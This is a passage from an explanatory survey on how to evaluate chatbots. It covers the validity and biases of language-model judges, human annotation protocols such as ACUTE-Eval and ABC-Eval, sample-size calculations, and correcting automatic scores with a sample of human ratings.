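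They also tested whether the judge ranked systems correctly, which matters more for a claim that one is better. Among the pairs of systems that people had rated significantly differently, the judge agreed with people about which was better in all 42 pairs for naturalness and in 43 of 51 for coherence. That is strong evidence for that judge on that task. But 12 systems make 66 pairs, so the test left out 24 pairs for naturalness and 15 for coherence because people's ratings did not differ significantly. It therefore can't show how often the judge would have picked a winner when people saw no clear difference.

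Zhang and Traum's two judges had correlations of 0.31 to 0.57 with two people, in the middle of this range. These studies suggest that agreement depends at least as much on the quality being judged and how different the systems are as on the judge.

### Why a second judge isn't a second opinion

Researchers often check one language-model judge by running another. Jang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) did this in *From What to Respond to When to Respond* for Timer, a three-billion-parameter chatbot that decides how long to wait before replying. If its partner is about to take a shower, it might write 20 minutes later and ask how it was. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the main judge, and GPT-4o scored the same samples to show that the results didn't depend on one judge.

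A second judge can rule out a quirk that only the first one has, but not a preference that both share. Suppose a judge's score is the sum of three independent parts: the quality that people perceive, a preference that people don't share, such as a taste for polished prose, and random noise. Two judges with the same first two parts but separate noise can agree equally well with each other while agreeing with people to very different degrees:

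| Variance from perceived quality | Variance from shared preference | Variance from noise | Correlation between judges | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 0.80 | 0 |

In the therapy study, the language-model judges seem to have agreed with each other more than with the experts. GPT-5-Nano and GLM-5 rated the naturalness of the sessions written by GPT-5-Nano at 4.39 and 4.81, while the experts rated a sample of them at 3.20. The judges also agreed on which four of the six models were best overall, but they agreed with the experts on little besides depth and progress.

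Jang and colleagues also had better evidence than their second judge, from twenty graduate students who compared Timer with GPT-4o without knowing which was which. Three students judged each example. On 200 single replies, the students agreed with Claude that GPT-4o was more natural (preferred in 57% of comparisons, against 19% for Timer) and that Timer's replies suited the elapsed time better (54% against 22%).

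The students also compared 80 whole conversations. Claude had given Timer the highest score of five models for choosing suitable delays, but the students preferred Timer in 40% of comparisons and GPT-4o in 37%, with the rest tied. This difference could easily be chance (p = 0.90). Claude could still be right, since 80 conversations may be too few to detect a modest advantage. But without the students, readers would have had only the judgments of two language models.

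### Length, order and a judge's own style

Gandhi and colleagues trained models on a judge's score, and the models learned to write long, reassuring replies that people never preferred to the real ones. People do sometimes prefer longer replies. For example, they preferred BlenderBot when it had to write at least 20 tokens. A judge's preference for length becomes a bias when it favors replies longer than people want. If one chatbot writes much more than another, a judge's preference between them should be checked on replies of similar length.

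If a judge comparing two replies favors the one that comes first in the prompt, the order can change which model wins. Suppose the judge decides on merit 70% of the time and picks the first reply the other 30%, and that model A should win 45% of comparisons. If A always comes first, it wins 0.7 × 45% + 30% = 61.5%. If each model comes first half the time, A wins 46.5%, so model B correctly comes out ahead, although by less than it should.

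Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, tested 15 language models as judges and found that the order in which two answers appeared affected the verdicts. This effect was too consistent to be chance, varied between judges and tasks, and depended strongly on the difference in quality between the answers. Pairwise judges therefore have the most trouble comparing chatbots of similar quality, which is when researchers most need help.

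Earlier work had found that language models tend to favour their own text, so Jang and colleagues, who were testing GPT-4o among other models, chose Claude as their main judge. Meng and colleagues checked GPT-5-Nano for this bias and found that it rated its own sessions lower than GLM-5 did on five of the six qualities. They took this as a sign that it wasn't inflating its scores.

However, a judge can score every model strictly and still favour itself, so the two judges' rankings are more informative. GPT-5-Nano ranked itself first, 0.14 points ahead of Phi-4, while GLM-5 ranked Phi-4 first, 0.09 ahead of GPT-5-Nano. These gaps are small, and the other models' scores don't show a consistent pattern of self-preference, so the evidence is mixed. The simplest precaution is to use a judge from a different company than any of the chatbots, though that doesn't help if models from different companies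 favour similar responses.

### A test for replacing an annotator

In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2025) tested 11 language models as judges on 20 datasets with human judgments, covering many kinds of text and many qualities. The models' agreement with people varied widely between models and datasets. It also depended on the quality being judged, the annotators' expertise, and whether a person or a model had written the text. They concluded that researchers should validate a judge against people on the task at hand before relying on it.

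That leaves open how much agreement is enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) proposed a rule in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It needs at least three human annotators and can work with 50 to 100 rated examples:

1. Leave out one annotator. For each example, compare that person's rating and the judge's rating with those of the remaining annotators, and record which is closer. A tie counts for both.
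2. Compute the share of examples on which the judge was at least as close as the person, $\rho_{\text{judge}}$, and the share on which the person was at least as close as the judge, $\rho_{\text{person}}$.
3. Test whether the judge is good enough, given an allowance ε for the time and money it saves:

$$\rho_{\text{judge}}>\rho_{\text{person}}-\varepsilon$$

4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. If the judge passes against at least half of them, researchers can justify using it in place of annotators.

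The suggested allowance is 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts, because experts cost more to replace.

Suppose that in 100 examples a person is closer 30 times, the judge is closer 25 times, and they tie 45 times. Then $\rho_{\text{judge}}$ is 0.70 and $\rho_{\text{person}}$ is 0.75, a gap of 0.05 with a standard error of about 0.07. If the person is an expert, the gap is two standard errors below the allowance ε of 0.2, so the judge passes. If the person is a crowdworker, ε is 0.1 and the gap is less than one standard error below it, so the judge fails. Because the result depends on the price of the annotators as well as on the ratings, anyone who reports a pass should also report ε.

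The test, which was designed to decide whether a judge can replace an annotator, is stricter than quoting a correlation because it compares the judge with a real alternative. But a claim about two chatbots also depends on errors that all go in the same direction. Suppose individual people's ratings vary by about one point, and a judge gives one chatbot's replies an extra 0.2 points for their style. The judge will often be as close to the other annotators as any one person is, so it could pass. With 300 replies per chatbot, averaging reduces the random error in people's ratings to about 0.06 points for each chatbot. The judge's extra 0.2 points remain however many replies it rates, and they would reverse the order if the chatbot it favors were really 0.1 points worse.

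### Cheap rankings and unproven ones

The main argument for judges is scale. Meng and colleagues generated 6,000 sessions, and their experts rated 120. A judge that has matched people on such a sample can rate the rest cheaply, and anyone with the same model and prompt can repeat the evaluation. *MultiTalk* recommends judges for comparing versions of a model during development, much as Mehri and Eskenazi recommended USR. Meng and colleagues suggest using judges to screen for depth and progress, and keeping experts for empathy and naturalness.

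The argument against trained metrics and language-model judges is that an unvalidated judge only replaces one stand-in for human opinion with another. F1 at least has a known formula, so a reader can work out why a string of common words gets a high score. A language model's reasons for a rating are much harder to trace, and its fluent explanations may make the score look better founded than it is. The company that runs the model can also change it, so last year's validation may not apply to today's version.

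Large language models are trained on far more conversations than USR's small networks, so their ability to judge should carry over better from one dataset to another. The results for coding assistants and speech models make that plausible. But the same kind of judge that ranked coding assistants correctly on naturalness could fail on the naturalness of therapy sessions, as GPT-5-Nano did. A validation supports a judge's ranking only if it used the same kind of conversation, the same question, and chatbots about as close in quality as the ones being compared.

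## When does a claim that one model is better need human annotation, and how much?

On Wizard of Wikipedia's familiar topics, the chatbot DRD beat the chatbot ZRKGC on both F1 and perplexity, but human annotators rated ZRKGC's replies higher. ZRKGC, by Li and colleagues, has a variable for how much of a chosen fact each reply uses. They trained it on Reddit conversations and Wikipedia sentences, without any knowledge-grounded dialogue. DRD, an earlier model by some of the same researchers, was trained on Wizard of Wikipedia's training conversations.

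| Measure | DRD, familiar topics | ZRKGC, familiar topics | DRD, new topics | ZRKGC, new topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 19.3 | 18.7 | 17.9 | 18.6 |
| Perplexity | 19.4 | 40.4 | 23.0 | 41.5 |
| Fluency (0–2) | 1.72 | 1.79 | 1.60 | 1.71 |
| Coherence with the context (0–2) | 1.65 | 1.73 | 1.57 | 1.70 |
| Relevance of the knowledge used (0–2) | 1.12 | 1.16 | 1.14 | 1.18 |

Judged by the automatic scores alone, DRD is the better model on familiar topics. On new topics the scores disagree, because ZRKGC has the better F1 and DRD has the better perplexity.

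Li and colleagues drew 500 random test examples for human rating (the paper doesn't make clear whether that means 500 from each test set). Three native speakers read each context, the wizard's Wikipedia sentence and the models' replies, without knowing which model wrote each reply. They scored every reply 0 (bad), 1 (fair) or 2 (good) on each quality. Their agreement was substantial, with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several raters, between 0.61 and 0.69.

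Li and colleagues attribute the perplexity gap to training data. DRD was trained on other conversations by the same kind of crowdworkers who wrote the test replies, and ZRKGC was not.

The rating gaps are small, and the paper reports no significance test for them. As a rough estimate, if ratings of single replies have a standard deviation of 0.5, the difference between two averages over 500 replies each would have a standard error of about 0.03. On new topics, the fluency gap would then be about three and a half standard errors and the coherence gap about four, which is strong evidence of a real difference. On familiar topics, both gaps would be just over two standard errors, or under two if the 500 examples covered both test sets. The gaps in knowledge relevance could easily be due to chance. So ZRKGC's lead on familiar topics is uncertain, but there is no sign that people preferred DRD,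 even though its much lower perplexity would suggest they did.

Li and colleagues also had people rate DialoGPT, the model trained on Reddit, and UniLM, a language model they had fine-tuned on Wizard of Wikipedia. UniLM had the lowest perplexity and the highest ratings. But among the other three models, the higher the perplexity, the higher the coherence rating, on both familiar and new topics. DialoGPT had by far the worst perplexity (84.0 on familiar topics) and the worst F1 (8.4), yet its coherence rating of 1.78 was second only to UniLM's. Its low F1 did reflect a weakness in using the supplied sentences, which it had not been trained to do, and its rating for relevance of knowledge was the lowest, at 0.82.

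### Which claims need people

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Model A predicts people's recorded replies better than model B | Perplexity on the same replies, with the same tokeniser |
| A new version of a model may be worse than the last one | A worse automatic score, with the data and decoding unchanged, is a reason to check |
| Chatbot A converses better than chatbot B | People's judgments, or a language-model judge that has matched people on similar comparisons |

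DRD predicts the wizards' replies better than ZRKGC does, and no human rating could change that, but better prediction does not show that DRD is better to talk to.

Automatic scores also help catch regressions, where a new version does worse than the old one. Perplexity tracked people's judgments closely across versions of Meena, so a team that retrains its chatbot every week can treat a jump in perplexity as a warning and read some replies to find out what went wrong.

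Even for versions of the same model, the scores can disagree. When Li and colleagues removed ZRKGC's variable for how much knowledge to use, perplexity on the most frequent topics in another dataset, Topical-Chat, improved from 44.2 to 34.2, but F1 fell from 16.6 to 13.9. They took the fall in F1 as evidence that the variable was useful. They collected no human ratings of the reduced version, so we don't know whether people would have agreed.

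The third claim needs human annotation whenever the chatbots differ in training data, access to outside text, or decoding. Each of these can change an automatic score without changing the quality of the conversation, or change the quality without changing the score. A judge model can replace human annotators if it has passed a check like the alternative annotator test on chatbots of similar quality.

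Using automatic scores to choose which chatbots people will rate means making the third claim without the evidence it needs. Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022) criticise competitions for this in *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, because the filter may remove the chatbot that people would have liked best. This nearly happened in ConvAI2, where Lost in Conversation, the crowdworkers' favourite, narrowly qualified from the automatic round in sixth place.

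### Rating replies and choosing between conversations

Human annotation can follow many protocols, and the choice affects the result. *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (Finch and Choi, 2020) surveyed 20 papers on chatbots from 2018 to 2020. In 16 of them, people judged replies to fixed contexts, as in the DRD comparison. People talked to the chatbot in only two. Judging single replies takes little work, but annotators can't tell from them whether a chatbot repeats itself or forgets what it said five turns ago.

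Li, Weston and Roller (2019), in *ACUTE-EVAL*, proposed showing people two whole conversations side by side and asking them to choose between the chatbots. They first tested 13 wordings of the question on conversations between a person and a weak chatbot. When asked which speaker was interesting and which was boring, 86.7% of annotators agreed, but only 69.6% did when asked which was "more boring to talk to". About 20 people answered each version, so some of that difference may be due to chance, but it's a reason to report the exact question.

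They then compared four Wizard of Wikipedia chatbots and human wizards in all ten possible pairs. ACUTE-Eval found significant differences in eight pairs, while the original study's ratings from 1 to 5 had found them in six.

But readers and participants can disagree sharply. Participants rated the human wizards 1.2 points higher than a retrieval chatbot with no access to Wikipedia. When other people read conversations of both kinds, they found the human more engaging only 48% of the time. This may be because the retrieval chatbot's lines were all written by people, so they read well, whereas a participant notices when a reply ignores what they just said.

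ACUTE-Eval also has a cheaper version in which each chatbot talks to itself. For seven PersonaChat models, this gave the same ranking as conversations with people, except for Hugging Face's ConvAI2 entry, which quickly degenerated when it talked to itself. It lost 81% of comparisons with Lost in Conversation in this version, compared with 54% when the chatbots talked to people.

In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) compared several protocols on the same chatbots. They tested the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot (the main model) against three others: the same model without its minimum reply length, the 90-million-parameter BlenderBot, and another 2.7-billion-parameter model trained only on Reddit. The table shows how often the main model won on which chatbot people would prefer for a long conversation. For the rating protocols, the researchers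 repeatedly drew ratings of the two models at random and counted how often the main model's were higher.

| Opponent | Choose a reply at every turn | Choose between whole conversations | Rate every reply | Rate the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum length | 74% | 77% | 55% | 58% |
| 90 million parameters | 49% | 56% | 59% | 60% |
| Trained only on Reddit | 93% | 70% | 64% | 71% |

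The difference in reply length was much clearer when people saw the two chatbots side by side. The Reddit model often wrote replies that didn't fit the conversation, and Smith and colleagues think this was most obvious to the people taking part in it. No protocol was best for all three comparisons.

The researchers judged a protocol by how strongly it favoured the main model, which they expected to be the best. That is reasonable for the Reddit model, but an earlier study had found no significant difference between the two BlenderBot sizes. For that pair, 60% might mean that the protocol is more sensitive, or only that it is biased towards the larger model.

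Win rates also depend on how researchers count people's choices. In the first column, each conversation counts as one win for the model that people chose on most turns after the first. Counting every turn separately would lower 74% to 67% on the same data. A team that tries several ways of counting and reports the most flattering one can make a modest preference look strong, so it should decide how to count before it sees the results.

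### Labelling what goes wrong

Labelling a chatbot's specific behaviours can help explain why it is better than another, which a rating doesn't do. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) introduced ABC-Eval, in which annotators answer yes-or-no questions about each of a chatbot's turns. The questions cover 16 behaviours, such as contradicting itself, ignoring the user or getting a fact wrong. Annotators must pass a training session for each group of labels.

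The researchers collected 400 conversations of about 30 turns with four chatbots, and applied four protocols to all of them. The next table shows how many differences between chatbots each protocol detected at the 5% level, using 32 conversations per chatbot, or 32 pairs of conversations for the protocol with direct choices. Three protocols each covered eight qualities, so with six pairs of chatbots each could detect up to 48 differences. ABC-Eval could detect up to 96.

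| Protocol | Annotation time | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|
| One rating per conversation | 2.8 minutes | 18 of 48 |
| Choice between two conversations | 4.4 minutes | 6 of 48 |
| Rating of every reply | 19.9 minutes | 26 of 48 |
| Yes-or-no labels on every reply | 25.6 minutes | 53 of 96 |

ACUTE-Eval found direct choices more sensitive than ratings, but here they were the least sensitive. One reason may be that there were only 32 choices, and a test on that few will usually miss a preference weaker than about 75%. Other possible reasons are that annotators could answer "neither" and that they judged much longer conversations than those in ACUTE-Eval.

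Labels for specific errors were particularly good for testing claims about those errors. Labeling self-contradictions separated five of the six pairs of chatbots, while rating consistency over the whole conversation separated two. The labels also identified a problem to fix, which was that 15–20% of the chatbots' replies violated common sense.

A chatbot that contradicts itself less isn't necessarily better overall, because it might have become dull. Finch and colleagues say that a single rating of each conversation may be the most cost-effective way to measure overall quality, and they recommend also using their labels to find specific strengths and weaknesses. So a paper that claims its chatbot contradicts itself less should count contradictions, and one that claims people like its chatbot better should ask people to rate it.

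### Repeating a live evaluation

The most direct protocol is to have people talk to each chatbot and rate the conversation. Ji and colleagues did this with five chatbot designs, each with and without a PersonaChat character, for a total of ten chatbots. Each crowdworker held six conversations of at least ten messages on topics they chose. After each conversation, they rated seven statements, such as that the conversation was fun, from 0 to 100.

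One of the six chatbots was deliberately bad and sent random lines from the training data with some words replaced. The researchers discarded workers who didn't rate it significantly below the other five, which removed about 30% of workers in the first run and 44% in the second. They also rescaled each worker's ratings to the same average and spread, so that harsh and generous workers counted equally.

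They repeated the whole experiment with the same settings. The ten chatbots' overall scores in the two runs correlated at 0.969. For 82% of the 45 pairs of chatbots, the two runs led to the same conclusion about whether one was significantly better.

The correlation is high, but partly because the chatbots varied so much in quality. In both runs, all six versions that pick replies from a stored list beat all four that write their own. The order within those groups changed between runs, and one chatbot moved from sixth place to fourth. For about eight of the 45 pairs, the two runs would have led to different conclusions.

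Ji and colleagues also scored the chatbots by word overlap on ConvAI2's test set, though not by unigram F1. The scores correlated negatively with the human ratings (−0.71 for BLEU-1, −0.80 for ROUGE-L, −0.88 for BLEU-4 and −0.32 for METEOR), so choosing the chatbot with the highest overlap would mostly have meant choosing a worse one. The retrieval chatbots are probably the reason, since, like ConvAI2's retrieval baseline, they can please people and still score low on overlap. The correlations would have been less extreme without such a mix of designs, but papers often use overlap scores to compare chatbots with different designs.

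Giving a chatbot a character generally didn't improve its human ratings and sometimes lowered them, contrary to a common assumption about PersonaChat.

Each run cost less than $250, mainly because the pay was low. Workers received $0.99 for six conversations, which took about 40 minutes, so they earned roughly $1.50 an hour. At the $20 an hour that Finch and colleagues aimed to pay, the first run's 1,525 conversations would have cost about $3,400.

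### How many judgments a comparison takes

Suppose people choose between chatbots A and B, and each choice is independent of the others. If the chatbots are equally good, A will win about half the time. A result is significant at the 5% level if equally good chatbots would produce a split at least as lopsided less than 5% of the time. The test's power is the chance of getting a significant result when A really is better, and researchers usually aim for 80%.

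If people prefer A with probability p, the number of choices needed is about

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\times 0.5+0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With 195 choices, A has to win about 57% of them for a significant result. If people truly prefer A 60% of the time, A's share of the wins will average 60% with a standard error of 3.5 points, so it will exceed 57% about four times in five.

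The costs below assume two new conversations for every choice and pay of $20 an hour. They also assume the median times from the ABC-Eval study, which were about 8 minutes to hold a conversation and 4.4 minutes to compare two.

| How often people truly prefer A | Independent choices needed | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 30 | $200 |
| 65% | 85 | $580 |
| 60% | 195 | $1,330 |
| 55% | 780 | $5,330 |
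| 52% | 4,900 | $33,500 |

Halving the preference rate's distance from 50% quadruples the number of human choices needed. A large improvement therefore takes few choices to show, and a team that expects one has little excuse for relying on F1. If the improvement is very small, reporting that the two chatbots are about equally good may be more sensible.

Researchers need more comparisons if they leave ties out of the test. If annotators call 30% of comparisons a tie, getting 195 decisive choices takes about 280 comparisons.

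For ratings, the number of conversations or replies needed from each chatbot is about

$$n=16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the ratings and Δ is the true difference between the averages. If ratings from 1 to 5 have a standard deviation of 1, a difference of 0.4 takes 100 conversations per chatbot, which is how many Finch and colleagues had. A difference of 0.1 takes 1,600.

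By these formulas, reliably detecting a 56% preference for the middle-sized BlenderBot over the largest would have taken about 540 comparisons, but the study used about 140. Zhang and Traum's 20 replies per system could reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more, so they would usually have missed a moderate difference between LAPDOG and its baseline. For DRD and ZRKGC, detecting a true fluency gap of 0.07 with a standard deviation of 0.5 would take about 800 replies from each model, more than Li and colleagues had people rate.

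Comparing many chatbots takes more judgments per pair than comparing two. Ten chatbots make 45 pairs, so even if they were all equally good, about two pairs would appear significantly different at the 5% level. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by 45, which roughly doubles the number of judgments needed per pair.

### When judgments aren't independent

These numbers assume that every judgment is new evidence. In practice, one person often makes many judgments, and some people consistently prefer long replies or a cheerful tone. If each person makes m judgments, and two judgments by the same person have a correlation of ρ, then n judgments are worth only

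$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Suppose 13 people make 15 choices each, for a total of 195, and ρ is 0.1. Those choices are worth about 81 independent ones, so the researchers would need about 470 choices to have the power they expected from 195. It is much better to recruit more people and have each of them make fewer choices.

The same formula applies when several people rate one reply. Li and colleagues' three raters produced as many as 1,500 ratings per model for each quality. If we treat their kappa of about 0.6 as the correlation between two ratings of the same reply, those 1,500 ratings carry as much information as about 680 independent ones. Rating a new reply usually adds more information than rating the same one again.

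Choices within a conversation are related too. Smith and colleagues treated the choices from five turns of a conversation as independent when they estimated how much worker time each protocol needs for a significant result. If any two choices in the same conversation have a correlation of 0.2, five of them give less information than three independent choices, so a protocol that collects them needs more worker time than estimated.

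ACUTE-Eval reuses conversations, so 100 conversations from each of two chatbots give 10,000 possible pairs to show people. But Smith and colleagues point out that if one chatbot's 100 conversations happen to be unusually good, more comparisons won't correct for that. ACUTE-Eval's developers limited each worker to a few comparisons and never showed the same pair of conversations twice. They found that a greater variety of pairs made the results more repeatable.

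Having both chatbots reply to the same contexts can also help. Some contexts are hard for every chatbot, and sharing them lets researchers analyse the difference between the two ratings in each context. If the two chatbots' ratings have a correlation of 0.3 across contexts, this reduces the number of contexts needed by 30%. If each chatbot writes five replies to each of 100 contexts, the sample size is still 100 contexts, and the test should treat the five replies as a group.

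### Correcting automatic scores with a few human ratings

Human ratings are expensive, but researchers can use a few of them to correct the bias in thousands of cheaper automatic scores. Suppose a language-model judge rates 5,000 replies from each of two chatbots and gives A an average of 4.5 and B an average of 4.3. People then rate a random 200 of each chatbot's replies. On those replies, the judge's ratings are on average 0.5 points higher than people's for A and 0.2 higher for B. Subtracting these errors gives 4.0 for A and 4.1 for B, which reverses the order.

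Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) used this idea to evaluate generated text in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*. Statisticians have since developed related methods under the name prediction-powered inference. Let $h_i$ be the human ratings of n replies, and let $s_j$ be the automatic scores of all N replies, which include those n. The estimate of the chatbot's average human rating is

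$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_i-\lambda s_i\right)+\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}s_j$$

The weight λ controls how much the estimate relies on the automatic score, and it was 1 in the example. If λ is 0, only the human ratings count. If the score is always too high by the same amount, the error cancels because it is added once and subtracted once. The estimate is right on average however bad the score is, as long as the human-rated replies are a random sample.

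An automatic score that correlates weakly with human ratings doesn't save many of them, though. With the best λ and far more automatic scores than human ratings, the share of human ratings saved is about the square of the correlation.

| Correlation with human ratings | Ratings saved | Ratings needed instead of 195 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 187 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 146 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 70 |

In Zhang and Traum's study, F1's correlation with people's ratings was at most 0.17, so using F1 would save about 3% of the human annotation. OpenAI's o1 had a correlation of up to 0.55, which would save about 30%. Chaganty and colleagues saved only 7–13% on summaries and question answering.

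Noise in the ratings also limits how many ratings an automatic score can save. If half of the variance in individual ratings is noise, even a score that perfectly predicts the average person's opinion has a correlation of only 0.71 with a single rating, and reduces the number of ratings needed by at most 50%. Clearer questions and better-trained raters therefore help both by making the ratings less noisy and by making the automatic score more useful.

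Researchers should estimate the correction separately for each chatbot. If they had pooled the 400 ratings in the example, they would have subtracted 0.35 from both averages and left the chatbots in the wrong order.

The simple correction above also requires people to rate a random sample of replies. *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (Mehri, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes an automatic evaluator that sends a reply to a person only when its confidence in its own rating is low. This uses people's time sensibly, but the replies they rate will be unusually difficult, so the correction would give a biased answer.

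### Are human ratings reliable enough?

A common objection is that human ratings are too noisy to be a standard for anything, and Finch and Choi provide some of the best evidence for it. One of them, who had more than three years of experience in dialogue research, rated 100 conversations between members of the public and a chatbot in Amazon's Alexa Prize competition. The users had already rated these conversations from 1 to 5. Cohen's kappa between the expert's and users' ratings was 0.13, and it rose only to 0.22 when the researchers reduced the scale to low and high. The users gave the top rating to 20 conversations, and the expert gave it to three.

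Their survey also shows why results are hard to compare across papers. The papers rated 21 differently named qualities, and 11 of those names appeared in only one paper. The nine papers that rated fluency used four different scales among them. Mehri and colleagues write that people sometimes give the same text significantly different ratings, and that mood can affect ratings. Smith and colleagues found that their ratings depended heavily on the collection day.

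Automatic scores are much more consistent, but consistency isn't enough to show which chatbot is better. In Ji and colleagues' study, recomputing BLEU-1 would still give higher scores to the chatbots that people liked less.

Random disagreement between individuals also matters less than it seems, because a comparative claim is about averages. If two people's ratings have a correlation of 0.5, the average ratings of two groups of 25 people have a correlation of 0.96. Averaging is how Ji and colleagues got a correlation of 0.969 between runs, even though the correlation between two individual workers was typically 0.6 to 0.7.

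Averaging ratings can't remove differences that affect a whole group of raters, such as one day's workers being stricter. Researchers can deal with this by collecting ratings for both chatbots at the same time from the same pool of people, as Smith and colleagues did. With ACUTE-Eval, later researchers can reuse published conversations, but they still need new people to choose between those conversations and their own.

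The choice of raters is harder to fix. The expert and the Alexa users may both have been right, since the users rated their own experience and the expert rated a transcript. Finch and Choi suspect that outsiders can't reliably infer how a participant felt, although one expert and one chatbot aren't enough to show it. The best evidence that people will enjoy talking to a chatbot comes from people who have talked to it. For a claim that the chatbot gets fewer facts wrong, a careful reader with access to Wikipedia is a better judge than someone who was enjoying the conversation.
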